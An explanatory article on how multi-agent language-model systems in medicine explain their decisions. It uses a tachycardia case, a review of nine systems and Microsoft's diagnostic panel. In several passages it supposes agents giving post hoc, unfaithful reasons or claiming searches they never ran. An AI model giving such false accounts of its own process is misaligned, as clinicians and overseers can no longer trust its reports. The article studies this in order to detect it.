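# Explainable agentic AI in healthcare: how multi-agent language-model systems try to make their decisions transparent

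## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to explain a medical decision?

Explainable agentic AI in healthcare is software that works through a medical task in several steps and gives an account of those steps along with its answer. It relies mostly on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model answers a question about a patient by generating text piece by piece. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop to plan steps, call other programs and act on the results. In a multi-agent system, several agents, usually with assigned roles, pass work to one another.

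The demand for explanations comes partly from how these systems work. In *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) point out that an error in one step can spread to later steps and to other agents, which makes it harder to detect and correct. The demand also comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization, which all stress transparency, explainability and human oversight in medical AI. These terms have different meanings, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

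### A patient with a fast heartbeat

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department after an hour of palpitations. She has poorly controlled asthma, although she uses her inhaler regularly. Her pulse is regular at 194 beats a minute, her blood pressure is 104/70 and she takes 18 breaths a minute. Massaging the carotid sinus, a pressure-sensitive spot in the neck, has not stopped the palpitations. The staff must decide what to do next.

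Her electrocardiogram fits a supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that arises above the lower chambers of the heart. In *Paroxysmal Supraventricular Tachycardia Treatment*, Villines, Singh and colleagues (2026) attribute about 90% of such rhythms to circuits that depend on the atrioventricular node, the electrical relay between the upper and lower chambers. Briefly blocking the node breaks the circuit. If the patient's circulation is stable, doctors start with physical manoeuvres such as carotid massage, which slow the node through the vagus nerve. If those fail, they inject adenosine, which blocks the node for a few seconds.

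Adenosine also narrows the airways. *Part 9*, the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on adult advanced life support, lists asthma as a contraindication because the drug can cause severe bronchospasm. Beta blockers, another option, raise a similar concern. That leaves verapamil and the similar drug diltiazem, which slow the node by blocking calcium channels. *Efficacy of Adenosine Versus Verapamil in Terminating Acute Attacks*, a systematic review from 2023, favours verapamil for stable patients and for patients with asthma. Verapamil is also the reference answer to the case. But it can lower blood pressure, so staff inject it slowly, and the American Heart Association advises against it when staff suspect systolic heart failure, a weakness of the heart's pumping action.

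### Five agents and a report

In the published case, a single agent proposes adenosine, flags the asthma, searches for guidance and switches to verapamil. Suppose instead that a hospital divides this work among five agents with common roles.

The planner receives the case and splits it into tasks: identify the rhythm, list the treatments, check them against her history, and write a recommendation. It is also the orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns tasks, sets their order and decides when to stop. An ordinary program with a fixed sequence could do the same job.

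The retrieval agent has tools, which are programs outside the model that an agent can call, such as a search engine, a dose calculator or an image analyser. It searches the hospital's records and a library of guidelines, then copies the relevant passages into the next agent's input before that agent answers. This process is called retrieval.

Next, the specialist, which may well be the same language model as the other agents but instructed to answer as a cardiologist, proposes adenosine. The critic, instructed to look for reasons against a proposal, checks the patient's history and objects that she has asthma. The orchestrator orders a second search, on adenosine in asthma. With the new passage in its input, the specialist proposes verapamil. The critic checks the precautions for that drug too and finds none that rules it out.

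The writer then produces a short report for the physician. It recommends 5 to 10 mg of verapamil, injected into a vein over at least two minutes, with blood pressure monitoring. It cites a guideline and lists the patient's asthma as the reason for avoiding adenosine. The agents also produce a reasoning trace, the visible text in which they set out their steps towards the answer.

### Kinds of explanation

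Collaco and colleagues separate transparency from explainability. Transparency is how much of a system's design and operation people can observe, which here means the agents' messages, the searches and the order in which they happened. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable justification for an output, such as that adenosine can close the airways of someone with asthma. A system can have either one without the other. Forty pages of agent messages provide transparency but are nearly useless in an emergency department, while a closed system can give a clear one-sentence justification and reveal nothing else. Transparency is also never complete. Yan and colleagues note that users can see which tool an agent called and what it returned, but not the process behind why, when and how the agent called it.

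An explanation is intrinsic if it is part of the process that produces the decision. The critic's objection is intrinsic because it led to the specialist's next proposal. A post hoc explanation comes after the decision and has no influence on it. If the writer composes its sentence about asthma after the choice of verapamil is final, that sentence is post hoc, even though it appears in the same report as the critic's objection and reads much the same. Hybrid systems combine both kinds.

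Explanations also differ in scope. Her physician wants a local explanation, which covers why the team recommended verapamil for this woman. The hospital committee that decides whether to install the software needs a global explanation, which covers how the system behaves across cases. For example, the committee may need to know whether the team checks for asthma every time before it recommends adenosine, or whether it handles older patients differently. Even many good local explanations wouldn't be enough to establish this, because each covers only one patient. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) also use "global" for accounts of the model's internal workings, which are harder to explain than its behavior across patients.

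The most familiar form of explanation is text, either the writer's sentence or the trace itself. Another form is retrieved evidence, such as a guideline passage, a research article, a database entry or a path through a network of medical facts. Collaco and colleagues class this as "example-based" explanation. The value of retrieved evidence depends on provenance, the recorded link from a claim back to the document, measurement or tool output it came from.

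The published case shows why the link is worth checking. The AI cites the 2015 guideline of the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and the Heart Rhythm Society on supraventricular tachycardia as the source for a strict contraindication of adenosine in reactive airway disease. The guideline's drug table is milder, listing reactive airway disease under "Exclude or Use With Caution" and bronchospasm as a rare adverse effect. The firmer wording is in the American Heart Association's 2025 text. The recommendation therefore holds up, but the table in the cited document offers less support for it than the AI's sentence implies.

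The remaining form is a set of weights on input features or concepts. A feature is a piece of the input, such as the pulse or the word "asthma"; a concept is something broader that a person would recognise, such as airway disease. The weights express how much each one contributed to the output. One way to get them is to alter the inputs and watch the output change. Another is to fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one for patients close to this one. Atakishiyev and colleagues write the second method as a search for the simple model *g* that minimises

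L(*f*, *g*; *N*) + λ·Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model, *N* is the neighbourhood of similar inputs, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* there, Ω measures how complicated *g* is, and λ sets the price of complication. For this patient *f* might be the probability that the specialist recommends verapamil. A large positive weight on asthma would mean that, among patients like her, the presence of asthma pushes that probability up.

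### A right answer with a false reason

Each of these forms can accompany a right or wrong answer and can misreport where the answer came from. An answer is accurate if it is right, which in this case means it matches the reference answer. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model".

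The plausibility of an explanation depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a lay reader while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader, because it is about how accurately the explanation reflects the way the software reached its decision.

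A second team of agents could return the same report, word for word, without using the patient's asthma to choose the drug. In this team, the specialist agent proposes verapamil from the start because the underlying model has learned from examination questions that verapamil is often the answer when carotid massage has failed. The writer agent adds the asthma afterwards because medical texts usually give it as the reason for preferring verapamil to adenosine. The answer is accurate and a cardiologist would accept the reason, but the report gives a false account of how the software chose the drug.

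The table sets this output beside three others that a team might give for the same woman, all of them invented.

| Answer | Reason in the report | What produced the answer | Accurate? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verapamil | Asthma rules out adenosine | Her asthma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verapamil | Asthma rules out adenosine | The failed massage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verapamil | The massage failed | The failed massage | Yes | Not to a cardiologist | Yes |
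| Adenosine | It is the usual drug after failed massage | That rule, with her asthma overlooked | No | Only to a reader who also overlooks the asthma | Yes |

The third row shows a problem with judging explanations by how good they sound. Its reason is medically the weakest of the verapamil rows, but it is the one that would alert a cardiologist to the shortcut.

Language models are prone to the mismatch in the second row, and not only in medicine. Atakishiyev and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards plausible text and to the model's lack of direct access to its own reasoning when it explains itself. In their example, a model starts with 10 apples, takes away 3, adds 5 and arrives at 12, writing out every step correctly. The steps do not show whether the model did the arithmetic or matched the question to a pattern from its training data. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that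 asking for an explanation can itself change the answer, which makes it hard to separate the decision from the explanation. Many tests of faithfulness change the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should.

### Why a physician should care

The physician treating a patient whose heart is beating 194 times a minute has the AI's recommendation and the reason for it, but no known correct answer to check them against. A convincing reason makes the physician more likely to give the drug, which helps only if the recommendation is right. A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer look right and so encourage over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output.

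Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Someone might reply that faithfulness doesn't matter here, because the asthma is in the record, the warning about adenosine is in the guideline, and the argument based on them is sound however the software arrived at verapamil. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They would have models lay out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who weighs the output as an argument.

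I think both positions are defensible, because they apply to different uses of the explanation.

The physician can check the report's full argument for this woman, and it is sound, but can't check what the report leaves out. After ten reports that cite asthma, a physician will reasonably conclude that the software looks for asthma, and may look less carefully in later patients. That conclusion is wrong for the second team, whose shortcut still produces verapamil for a man with no asthma, a failed carotid massage and suspected systolic heart failure. The American Heart Association advises avoiding verapamil in such a patient.

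### Explaining a sequence of actions

Most older methods of explanation assume a single prediction. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write this as *y* = *f*(*x*): patient data *x* go in, an output *y* comes out, and the explanation relates one to the other. An agent's work has a different shape, a trajectory of states, actions and observations:

τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

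In the invented team, the state *s* at some step includes the case notes, the current proposal and the critic's objection. The action *a* is the search on adenosine in asthma, and the observation *o* is the passage it returns. The passage becomes part of the next state, and the loop continues.

With a group of agents, there are intermediate decisions to explain as well as the final one. A weight on the word "asthma" may account for the final choice of drug, but it does not explain why the orchestrator ordered a second search or stopped after two rounds of criticism. Chaduvula and colleagues describe the new question as why the agent took this action now, given the alternatives open to it. Answering it requires a record of the agent's memory, the evidence it had retrieved and the tools it could have called at that moment.

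An error by one agent can also carry through the rest of the sequence. Suppose the retrieval agent summarises a patient's record and leaves out her asthma. The specialist proposes adenosine, the critic finds nothing against it in the summary, and the writer reports that no contraindication turned up. Every later agent has handled its input properly and could explain its own step faithfully, but the recommendation is still dangerous. An explanation that starts from the specialist's reasoning misses the retrieval agent's omission.

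A reasoning trace may not match what the agents did. For example, an agent may write that it consulted a guideline when the system's log shows no search. For this reason, Chaduvula and colleagues regard reasoning traces as necessary but insufficient. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the corresponding action, tool output and change of state, and flagging any mismatches. In a team, the agent that writes the report needs this check most, because it describes other agents' work using only the text they passed along.

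## Which explainable multi-agent systems exist, and how were they found?

The five-agent team that recommended verapamil is hypothetical, but developers have built similar systems. Collaco and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in the United States searched for such systems in a scoping review published in April 2026 and found nine, one of which has only one agent. A scoping review maps what researchers have published on a subject without pooling the results into an overall estimate of benefit.

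### From 1,102 records to nine systems

On 24 November 2025, the reviewers searched two medical databases (PubMed and Embase) and two engineering and computing databases (IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library), combining terms for explainable agentic AI with terms for healthcare. To qualify, a system had to pursue a goal on its own, by reasoning through several steps or splitting the task into parts, and its developers had to describe a feature that explains or justifies its output. The reviewers accepted prototypes and preprints (papers posted before peer review), in any language and from any year.

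The four databases returned 1,102 records, or 1,042 without duplicates. The reviewers read 72 papers in full and rejected 63: 27 because the system was not agentic, 17 because it had no explanation feature or an unclear one, 12 because it had no healthcare application, and 7 because the paper reported too little about outcomes.

The 17 rejections give a rough idea of how common explanation is. If each paper was rejected only for the reason the reviewers recorded, then 26 of the 72 papers described healthcare agents with adequate results, and nine of those 26, about a third, had a recognisable method of explanation. The share among all medical agents is probably lower, because the search targeted explainable systems.

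The ACM Digital Library returned more than 80,000 results, so the reviewers limited that search to titles and abstracts, and they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant papers as a result. They did not search the preprint servers arXiv and medRxiv directly, although three of their nine systems come from preprints. The seven rejections over missing outcomes also seem inconsistent with the stated criteria, which allow prototype descriptions and architecture papers and do not list missing outcomes as a reason for exclusion.

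### The nine systems

| System | Task | Agents | Coordination | Forms of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM-RAG | Classify chest X-rays and write reports | Pneumonia, COVID-19, normal, radiologist, report writer | Stages: disease agents, then the report | Text; guidelines; concept scores and heatmaps |
| ENTAgents | Answer ear, nose and throat questions | Drafter, revisor, supervisor, search agents | Draft-and-revise loop | Text; guidelines or cases |
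| ArgMed-Agents | Choose treatments | Generator, verifier, reasoner | Generator with verifier | Text, set out as arguments and objections |
| ADAM-1 | Detect Alzheimer's disease from clinical and microbiome data | Computation, summary, classification | Stages: computation, then interpretation | Text; research literature; feature weights |
| DrugAgent | Predict whether a drug acts on a given protein | Coordinator, AI model, knowledge graph, search, reasoning | Manager | Text; literature; paths through a knowledge graph |
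| EMAI | Summarise radiology reports | Manager, experience retrieval, report retrieval, findings analysis, impression writer | Manager | Text, including general rules; similar reports |
| DSM5AgentFlow | Screen for and diagnose mental disorders | Therapist, client, diagnostician | Staged dialogue | Text; passages from the DSM-5 manual |
| BRAD | Find biomarkers and write up the analysis | One agent with several tools | None between agents | Text; literature and database citations |
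| CASSIA | Identify cell types from gene activity | Annotator, validator, formatter, quality scorer, reporter | Generator with verifier | Text; marker genes and database entries |

Only six of the nine systems deal with clinical questions. The other three, DrugAgent, BRAD and CASSIA, serve biomedical research, where the reader of an explanation is a scientist who, unlike a physician in an emergency department, can usually run another experiment before anyone acts on the answer.

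All nine systems are at an early stage. Collaco and colleagues class CBM-RAG, ENTAgents, ArgMed-Agents, DSM5AgentFlow and BRAD as proofs of concept. Developers tested the other four on benchmarks or existing data. None of the nine papers reports prospective clinical deployment, in which clinicians use a system on new patients while researchers record the results.

### How the agents share the work

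What a multi-agent system needs to explain depends on how its agents divide the work. In DrugAgent and EMAI, a manager agent coordinates the others. DrugAgent's manager can draw on a machine-learning model, a network of biomedical facts and a literature search. If those sources disagree, a reader needs to know how the system resolved the disagreement. The reader also needs to know what the manager never asked for, which is harder to see because an agent produces no messages if it isn't given a task.

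In ENTAgents, one agent drafts an answer to a question about the ear, nose or throat, and another revises it. Search agents supply material, and a supervisor oversees the exchange. Comparing the successive drafts shows what changed, but the reason for a change appears only if the revising agent writes it down.

A verifier, unlike a reviser, leaves the rewriting to the agent that made the proposal. *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern in the most detail. Its generator proposes a treatment and argues for it. The verifier then works through a set of critical questions, such as whether the treatment has caused side effects in this patient and whether an alternative would achieve the same goal. If an answer counts against the proposal, the verifier sends back the reason, and the generator responds with a new argument that attacks the old one. In one example,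 the generator first proposes the antidepressant paroxetine, the verifier objects because of side effects, and the agents settle on trazodone.

The loop stops when no new arguments appear. Hong and colleagues also limit the length of the dialogue and allow at most four proposed decisions, to keep the agents from repeating themselves. A reasoner agent then uses a conventional program to work out which arguments survive the objections. Readers can see an objection to each abandoned proposal. But the generator and the verifier are the same language model with different instructions, so a gap in the model's medical knowledge is likely to affect both. Some runs used GPT-3.5-turbo and others GPT-4, both long superseded. CASSIA has a similar loop, in which a validator checks the cell type that an annotator proposes.

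In DSM5AgentFlow, a therapist agent interviews a client agent, and a diagnostician agent then reasons about the conversation using the diagnostic criteria of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. The diagnostician can therefore cite particular answers from the interview in its explanation. In the published system, the client is also a language model rather than a real patient, so the dialogue tests the workflow more than it tests diagnosis.

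The remaining systems have less back-and-forth between agents. *CBM-RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2025) combines several retrieval agents with a model that classifies X-rays using concepts a radiologist would recognise. Separate agents handle the disease-specific reasoning, then another writes the report. ADAM-1 likewise separates computation from interpretation. BRAD's single agent chooses among tools and runs them in stages.

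*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review, compares the strengths and risks of such arrangements. A fixed sequence is the easiest to validate, but it adapts poorly and can pass an error along unnoticed. Teams with a lead agent can take on open-ended problems, but their errors compound and responsibility is hard to locate. These are qualitative judgements, not measurements. Fan and colleagues also conclude that the more freedom a system has to choose its own path, the more important it is to evaluate the path as well as the answer.

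### What the systems show their users

All nine systems give explanations in text. All but ArgMed-Agents add retrieved evidence, such as guidelines, papers or database entries. Only CBM-RAG and ADAM-1 also give weights on features or concepts and combine intrinsic with post hoc explanation. Collaco and colleagues class the other seven as purely intrinsic.

Global explanation is just as rare. ADAM-1 summarises which features mattered across the whole patient group, and EMAI derives general rules from clusters of past radiology reports. The other seven explain one case or one query at a time. To learn how one of those seven behaves across patients, a hospital committee would have to run its own tests on many cases.

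The count of seven intrinsic explanations may include some that are really post hoc, meaning that they justify an answer the system had already reached. Collaco and colleagues call an explanation intrinsic when the system generates it during its reasoning or decision-making workflow, but they did not test whether the text affected the answer. They acknowledge that a structured reasoning trace may be a plausible rationalisation, and they note that DSM5AgentFlow's developers did not formally validate its rationales against the process behind the diagnosis.

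### How far to trust the list

The reviewers reported each system's outcomes as its developers described them, without verifying them. The benefits listed in the reviewers' summary table, such as "improved transparency", "improved decision traceability" and "transparent, auditable assessments", are therefore best read as what developers believe their systems achieve. The last phrase describes DSM5AgentFlow, whose developers never formally tested trust or usability with users.

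The classification is also provisional. Collaco and colleagues adapted it from older schemes for explaining single predictions, and nobody has formally validated the new version. BRAD illustrates one weakness. The reviewers correctly describe BRAD as having a single agent, but a few paragraphs later they write that all the systems rely on multi-agent workflows, and they use this to explain why explanations arise during the work and not afterwards. BRAD produces the same kind of running explanation with only one agent, so a system doesn't need several agents to show its steps, though they may be useful for other reasons.

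A more serious problem is that the review included only systems whose developers explicitly reported explanation features. The reviewers acknowledge that this favours systems already framed as explainable. Five of the nine papers have "explainable", "interpretable" or "interpretability" in the title, which supports their point.

Collaco and colleagues discuss but exclude GPT-Plan, an agent for planning radiotherapy, and ChatExosome, which helps to diagnose liver cancer. They say both systems convey their reasoning mainly through conversation, planning traces or cited sources, and lack explanation mechanisms that their developers have explicitly defined and systematically evaluated. The standard is reasonable, but these systems differ little from the nine included ones, most of which also rely on traces and cited sources. Requiring systematic evaluation would shorten the list, because the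 reviewers say elsewhere that most of the studies do not systematically assess whether the explanations are faithful or whether clinicians understand them.

### Hundreds of medical agents

Broader surveys show how small this group is. For *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their final search on 21 October 2025, about a month before the Mayo Clinic search. They started with almost the same number of records as the Mayo Clinic team, 1,106, but included 223 studies, mostly because their criteria were broader. They did not require explanation, and they counted a system as an agent if it had any one of several properties, such as calling tools as needed or keeping a memory between steps. Fan and colleagues used a similarly broad definition, searched up to 23 July 2026, and provisionally included 557 studies.

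The searches used different databases, dates and definitions, so dividing nine by 223 or 557 would not give the share of medical agents that are explainable. Many of the systems in the larger surveys also display reasoning or cite sources without emphasizing it. A stricter definition of an agent can shorten a list drastically, even when explainability is not a criterion. Fan and colleagues describe another review, led by Collaco, that applied a restrictive definition of agentic AI to healthcare and included only seven studies.

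The surveys are more informative about what their authors thought worth recording. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) scored 49 studies from October 2023 to June 2025 on 29 features, including planning, memory, error recovery and privacy. Explanation is not one of the 29, though the definitions of other features mention rationales and audit trails. The omission is meaningful because Vatsal and colleagues built their broader categories from mechanisms that recurred in several papers and that they could score consistently. Fan and colleagues also leave explanation out of their eight core capabilities of medical agents. They do say that developers should evaluate evidence tracing, but find that developers evaluate it less consistently than accuracy.

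This is a change from the early days of medical AI. Fan and colleagues point out that MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antimicrobial treatment, could explain its conclusions. People had written its rules by hand, which made its reasoning transparent but also made the program brittle and laborious to maintain.

Messages and citations that could help explain a decision are nevertheless common in today's agents. Vatsal and colleagues found that about 82% of their 49 systems had a full multi-agent design and that 37 of the 49 drew fully on external knowledge. Xu and colleagues list stronger explainability as a benefit of using tools, because each call can leave a log entry and a link to its source. This evidence suggests that the nine systems are built much like other agents. For most of the nine, the difference is that the developers present the messages and citations as an explanation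 and make explanation part of the system's purpose.

The lack of clinical testing also extends to other healthcare agents. Xu and colleagues find that research on these agents remains concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings. In *Clinical AI agents*, a short review from November 2026, Ardic (2026) still describes the evidence as mostly technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks.

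### Systems that came too late for the review

New systems have appeared since the search. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (2026) presents Vivaldi, a team of agents for emergency departments that is much like the invented one. A triage agent computes safety measures and thresholds for the patient, a doctor agent forms and revises hypotheses from trends in the vital signs, and a consultant agent criticises them. A coder agent runs the calculations and draws the graphs, and a synthesiser writes the explanation, which is the purpose of the whole system.

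*HeartAgent* (2026) covers cardiology diagnosis and reports scores for the quality of its explanations. On hospital records from the MIMIC database, the system scored between 0.479 and 0.547 across three language models, 37% to 46% better than competing methods. When it ran on Llama-3.3-70B, 86% of its explanations scored above 4 on a five-point scale for factual accuracy, against 56% for a rival method, Dual-Inf, on the same model. Scoring explanations is an advance on only describing them as transparent, but the factual ratings don't test whether the explanations are faithful.

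## What does a record of the agents' steps tell a clinician?

Every system in the Mayo Clinic review gives users some text, much of which records the agents' steps, such as a first draft, an objection, a search, and a second draft. This record is useful as an explanation only if a clinician can learn something from it that isn't in the answer.

### The argument for readable conversation

Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, argue that people can hardly follow the work of a single language model because it all happens internally. Agents have to hand their work to one another, and they do so in ordinary language, so a person can read what they exchanged.

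One example is a radiology consultation with six agents. The first searches the medical literature, and the second summarises each document it finds. The next three use the summaries to develop answers independently, each reasoning in a different way. The sixth picks the best answer, or restarts the process with a narrower search if none is good enough.

If this team recommends the wrong scan, a radiologist who sees only the recommendation can reject it but can't tell what went wrong. With the agents' messages, the radiologist can check, without knowing how the model works internally, whether the search found the right guideline, whether the summary left out an exception, and whether one of the three drafts was right but the sixth agent didn't choose it.

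This is a good argument for keeping the messages, but Salehi and colleagues call the transparency a potential advantage and cite no test of it. Later in the review, they warn that a multi-agent system may be harder to interpret than a single agent, and that "black-box agent interactions" may break rules on explainable medical AI. Both points can be true, because each message is readable but a reader has to follow many of them and still can't see why the model wrote any one of them.

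The agents' job titles can also mislead. Salehi and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which most open-source models of the time could not collaborate effectively. Some failed to follow complex instructions, and others did not stay in their roles. The label "quality control" on a message therefore shows what the developers told the agent to do, but the reader still has to check whether the agent did it.

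### Drafts and revisions

ENTAgents, which answers ear, nose and throat questions, leaves the simplest such record. Its users see each agent's output step by step, along with the clinical guidelines or similar cases that the search agents found. Collaco and colleagues report an 11.3% improvement in question-answering accuracy over baseline language models, which they link to the system's ability to correct itself. They don't specify whether the figure is in percentage points or a relative increase. From a baseline of 70%, a gain of 11.3 percentage points would bring accuracy to 81.3%, while a relative increase of 11.3% would bring it to about 78%.

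Either way, the figure measures only the answers, so ENTAgents would get the same score if its users saw none of the messages. It is also unclear which part of the system produced the gain. The revisor may have caught errors, the search agents may have supplied facts that the baseline lacked, or using more computation on each question may have helped. To find out, the developers would have to remove one part at a time and run the questions again.

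A clinician can make a rougher comparison for a single question by reading the successive drafts. If the first draft already had the right answer, the revisions added little. If the first was wrong and the second right, something added between them, such as a new guideline passage or a comment from the revisor, may have caused the correction. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second draft can differ from the first even when nothing useful was added.

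### An interview with a simulated client

In DSM5AgentFlow, the record includes the whole interview between the therapist agent and the client agent. In a step-by-step rationale, the diagnostician agent tags the client's replies as evidence and links them to DSM-5 criteria, with the relevant passages of the manual.

A client might say, "I haven't enjoyed anything since the spring", and the diagnostician might tag this as loss of interest, one of the criteria for major depression. A psychiatrist can check whether the client said it, whether the manual lists the criterion, and whether the statement fits the criterion. A psychiatrist may also notice if the therapist never asked about periods of unusually high energy and little sleep. Without that question, the team has no good basis for choosing depression over bipolar disorder, even if the tags match the criteria.

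Collaco and colleagues report that the system reached an F1 score of up to 77%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the system's positive diagnoses that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but very different systems can have the same F1. Suppose a group includes 100 clients with depression and a larger number without it. One system recognises 95 of the 100 but also diagnoses depression in 52 people who don't have it. Another recognises only 63 but makes one false diagnosis. Both have an F1 of about 77%. The first might be acceptable for screening if a clinician interviews everyone it flags. The second would miss 37 people who need help. "Up to 77%" also means that 77% is the best of the reported results.

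The larger problem is that the client is simulated. It has no illness, so its correct diagnosis can come only from the description it was given. The model that plays the client has also learned from textbook accounts of mental disorders, and may describe its symptoms in much the same terms as the manual. Real patients play down their drinking, answer a different question from the one they were asked, or come in about back pain. The F1 score shows that the diagnostician can often recover a diagnosis from a simulated conversation, but it doesn't give the error rate for real patients. It also counts only diagnoses, so it doesn't measure whether the tagged replies led to them.

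### A validator and a score

CASSIA adds a review and a quality score to the record. It helps researchers identify cell types in data from single-cell RNA sequencing, a method that measures which genes are active in individual cells. Software groups cells with similar activity, and a researcher then has to name each group's cell type from its marker genes, the genes characteristic of one type. CASSIA gives the researcher an annotator agent's proposed name and reasoning, a validator agent's comments, the supporting genes and database entries, and a quality score from another agent.

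Collaco and colleagues report that CASSIA improved the accuracy of these annotations by 12% to 41% across large cell populations. The range is so wide that the benefit must depend heavily on the data or the method used for comparison. This figure, too, measures the whole system, which combines several agents with confidence scores and a consensus procedure, so the improvement can't be credited to the validator.

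A validator adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the annotator. Suppose an annotator mislabels 20 groups out of 100, and a validator with independent knowledge catches 80% of the errors. Four wrong labels remain. Now suppose both agents run on the same language model, and half of the errors come from a gap in that model's knowledge. The validator misses all ten of those and catches eight of the other ten, so 12 wrong labels remain. In both cases the researcher sees a proposal followed by an approval, and can't tell from the two messages whether the validator had independent knowledge. Studies of agent discussions have measured such failures, and the problem gets worse when approval makes readers stop checking.

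When a language model gives an annotation a quality score of 90 out of 100, the annotation does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being correct. That would be true if the scores were calibrated, meaning that they matched the frequency of right answers, so that about 90% of annotations with a score of 90 were correct. If experiments later confirm only 140 of 200 annotations with that score, the real chance of being right was 70%. The score might still be useful for ranking if annotations that score 90 are right more often than those that score 60. To read it as a probability, researchers would first have to compare many scores with known answers, preferably on tissue like their own. Collaco and colleagues note that the effect of CASSIA's confidence scores on real decisions is still unknown.

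### Five physicians played by one model

The best-tested system of this kind is Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which is not among the Mayo Clinic review's nine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a virtual panel of five physicians, all played by a single language model. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist silently checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders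 tests or commits to a diagnosis.

To test the panel, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. The panel first receives two or three sentences about the patient. Another language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only when the panel requests it. A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers also estimated the cost of every test from the prices of a large US health system and added $300 for each physician visit.

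The main results used OpenAI's o3, a model that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, on the 56 newest cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison with physicians attracted the most attention but is the least fair, because the 21 physicians were generalists working without search engines, colleagues or specialists. The comparison with o3 alone is more useful because it isolates the effect of the panel. Without a budget, the panel cut costs by about 40%, a statistically significant change, and raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, which was not significant. So a single panel mostly changed which tests o3 ordered. Weaker models gained more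 accuracy from the same arrangement.

Nori and colleagues also examined some cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of exposure to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

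Nori and colleagues credit such changes of course to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger. The records make this explanation plausible, but the experiments compared whole configurations of the panel and so did not isolate the effect of each role. A run without Dr. Challenger would show how much that role contributes. Without such a run, the better choices might equally come from the instruction to consider costs, or from asking the model to write down several hypotheses.

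### The study in *Science*

A peer-reviewed study of MAI-DxO appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Lapid's Reuters report, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, describes a fairer comparison than the one in 2025, because the physicians could use textbooks and the internet. The system was still more than twice as accurate as the physicians on the journal cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* gives the scores on those cases as 83% for the system and 36% for the physicians. On a second set of cases, from patients admitted through emergency departments, it gives them as 80% and 47%.

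The second set is closer to everyday medicine, but it includes only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excludes those who went straight to intensive care. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the records, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the other records have a similar error rate, some correct answers are counted as wrong, and vice versa.

Neither set of scores covers the explanations. *SDBench*, the benchmark's website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, lists two measures for each case: whether the diagnosis is correct and how much the tests cost. Nori told Reuters that the team also measures "how judiciously and carefully" the system works up a case, but the benchmark measures this by cost. A panel that gave nonsensical reasons for its tests would score as well as one that gave excellent reasons, provided both ordered the same tests and reached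 the same diagnosis. The benchmark does not score whether the panel's remarks are accurate, whether they influenced its choices, or whether a physician who read them would catch more of its errors.

The next study may come closer to that last question, though mainly because of where it takes place. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan to test the system on triage in emergency waiting rooms. According to Libnanews, patients will interact with the system directly, and the researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians.

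### One case from beginning to end

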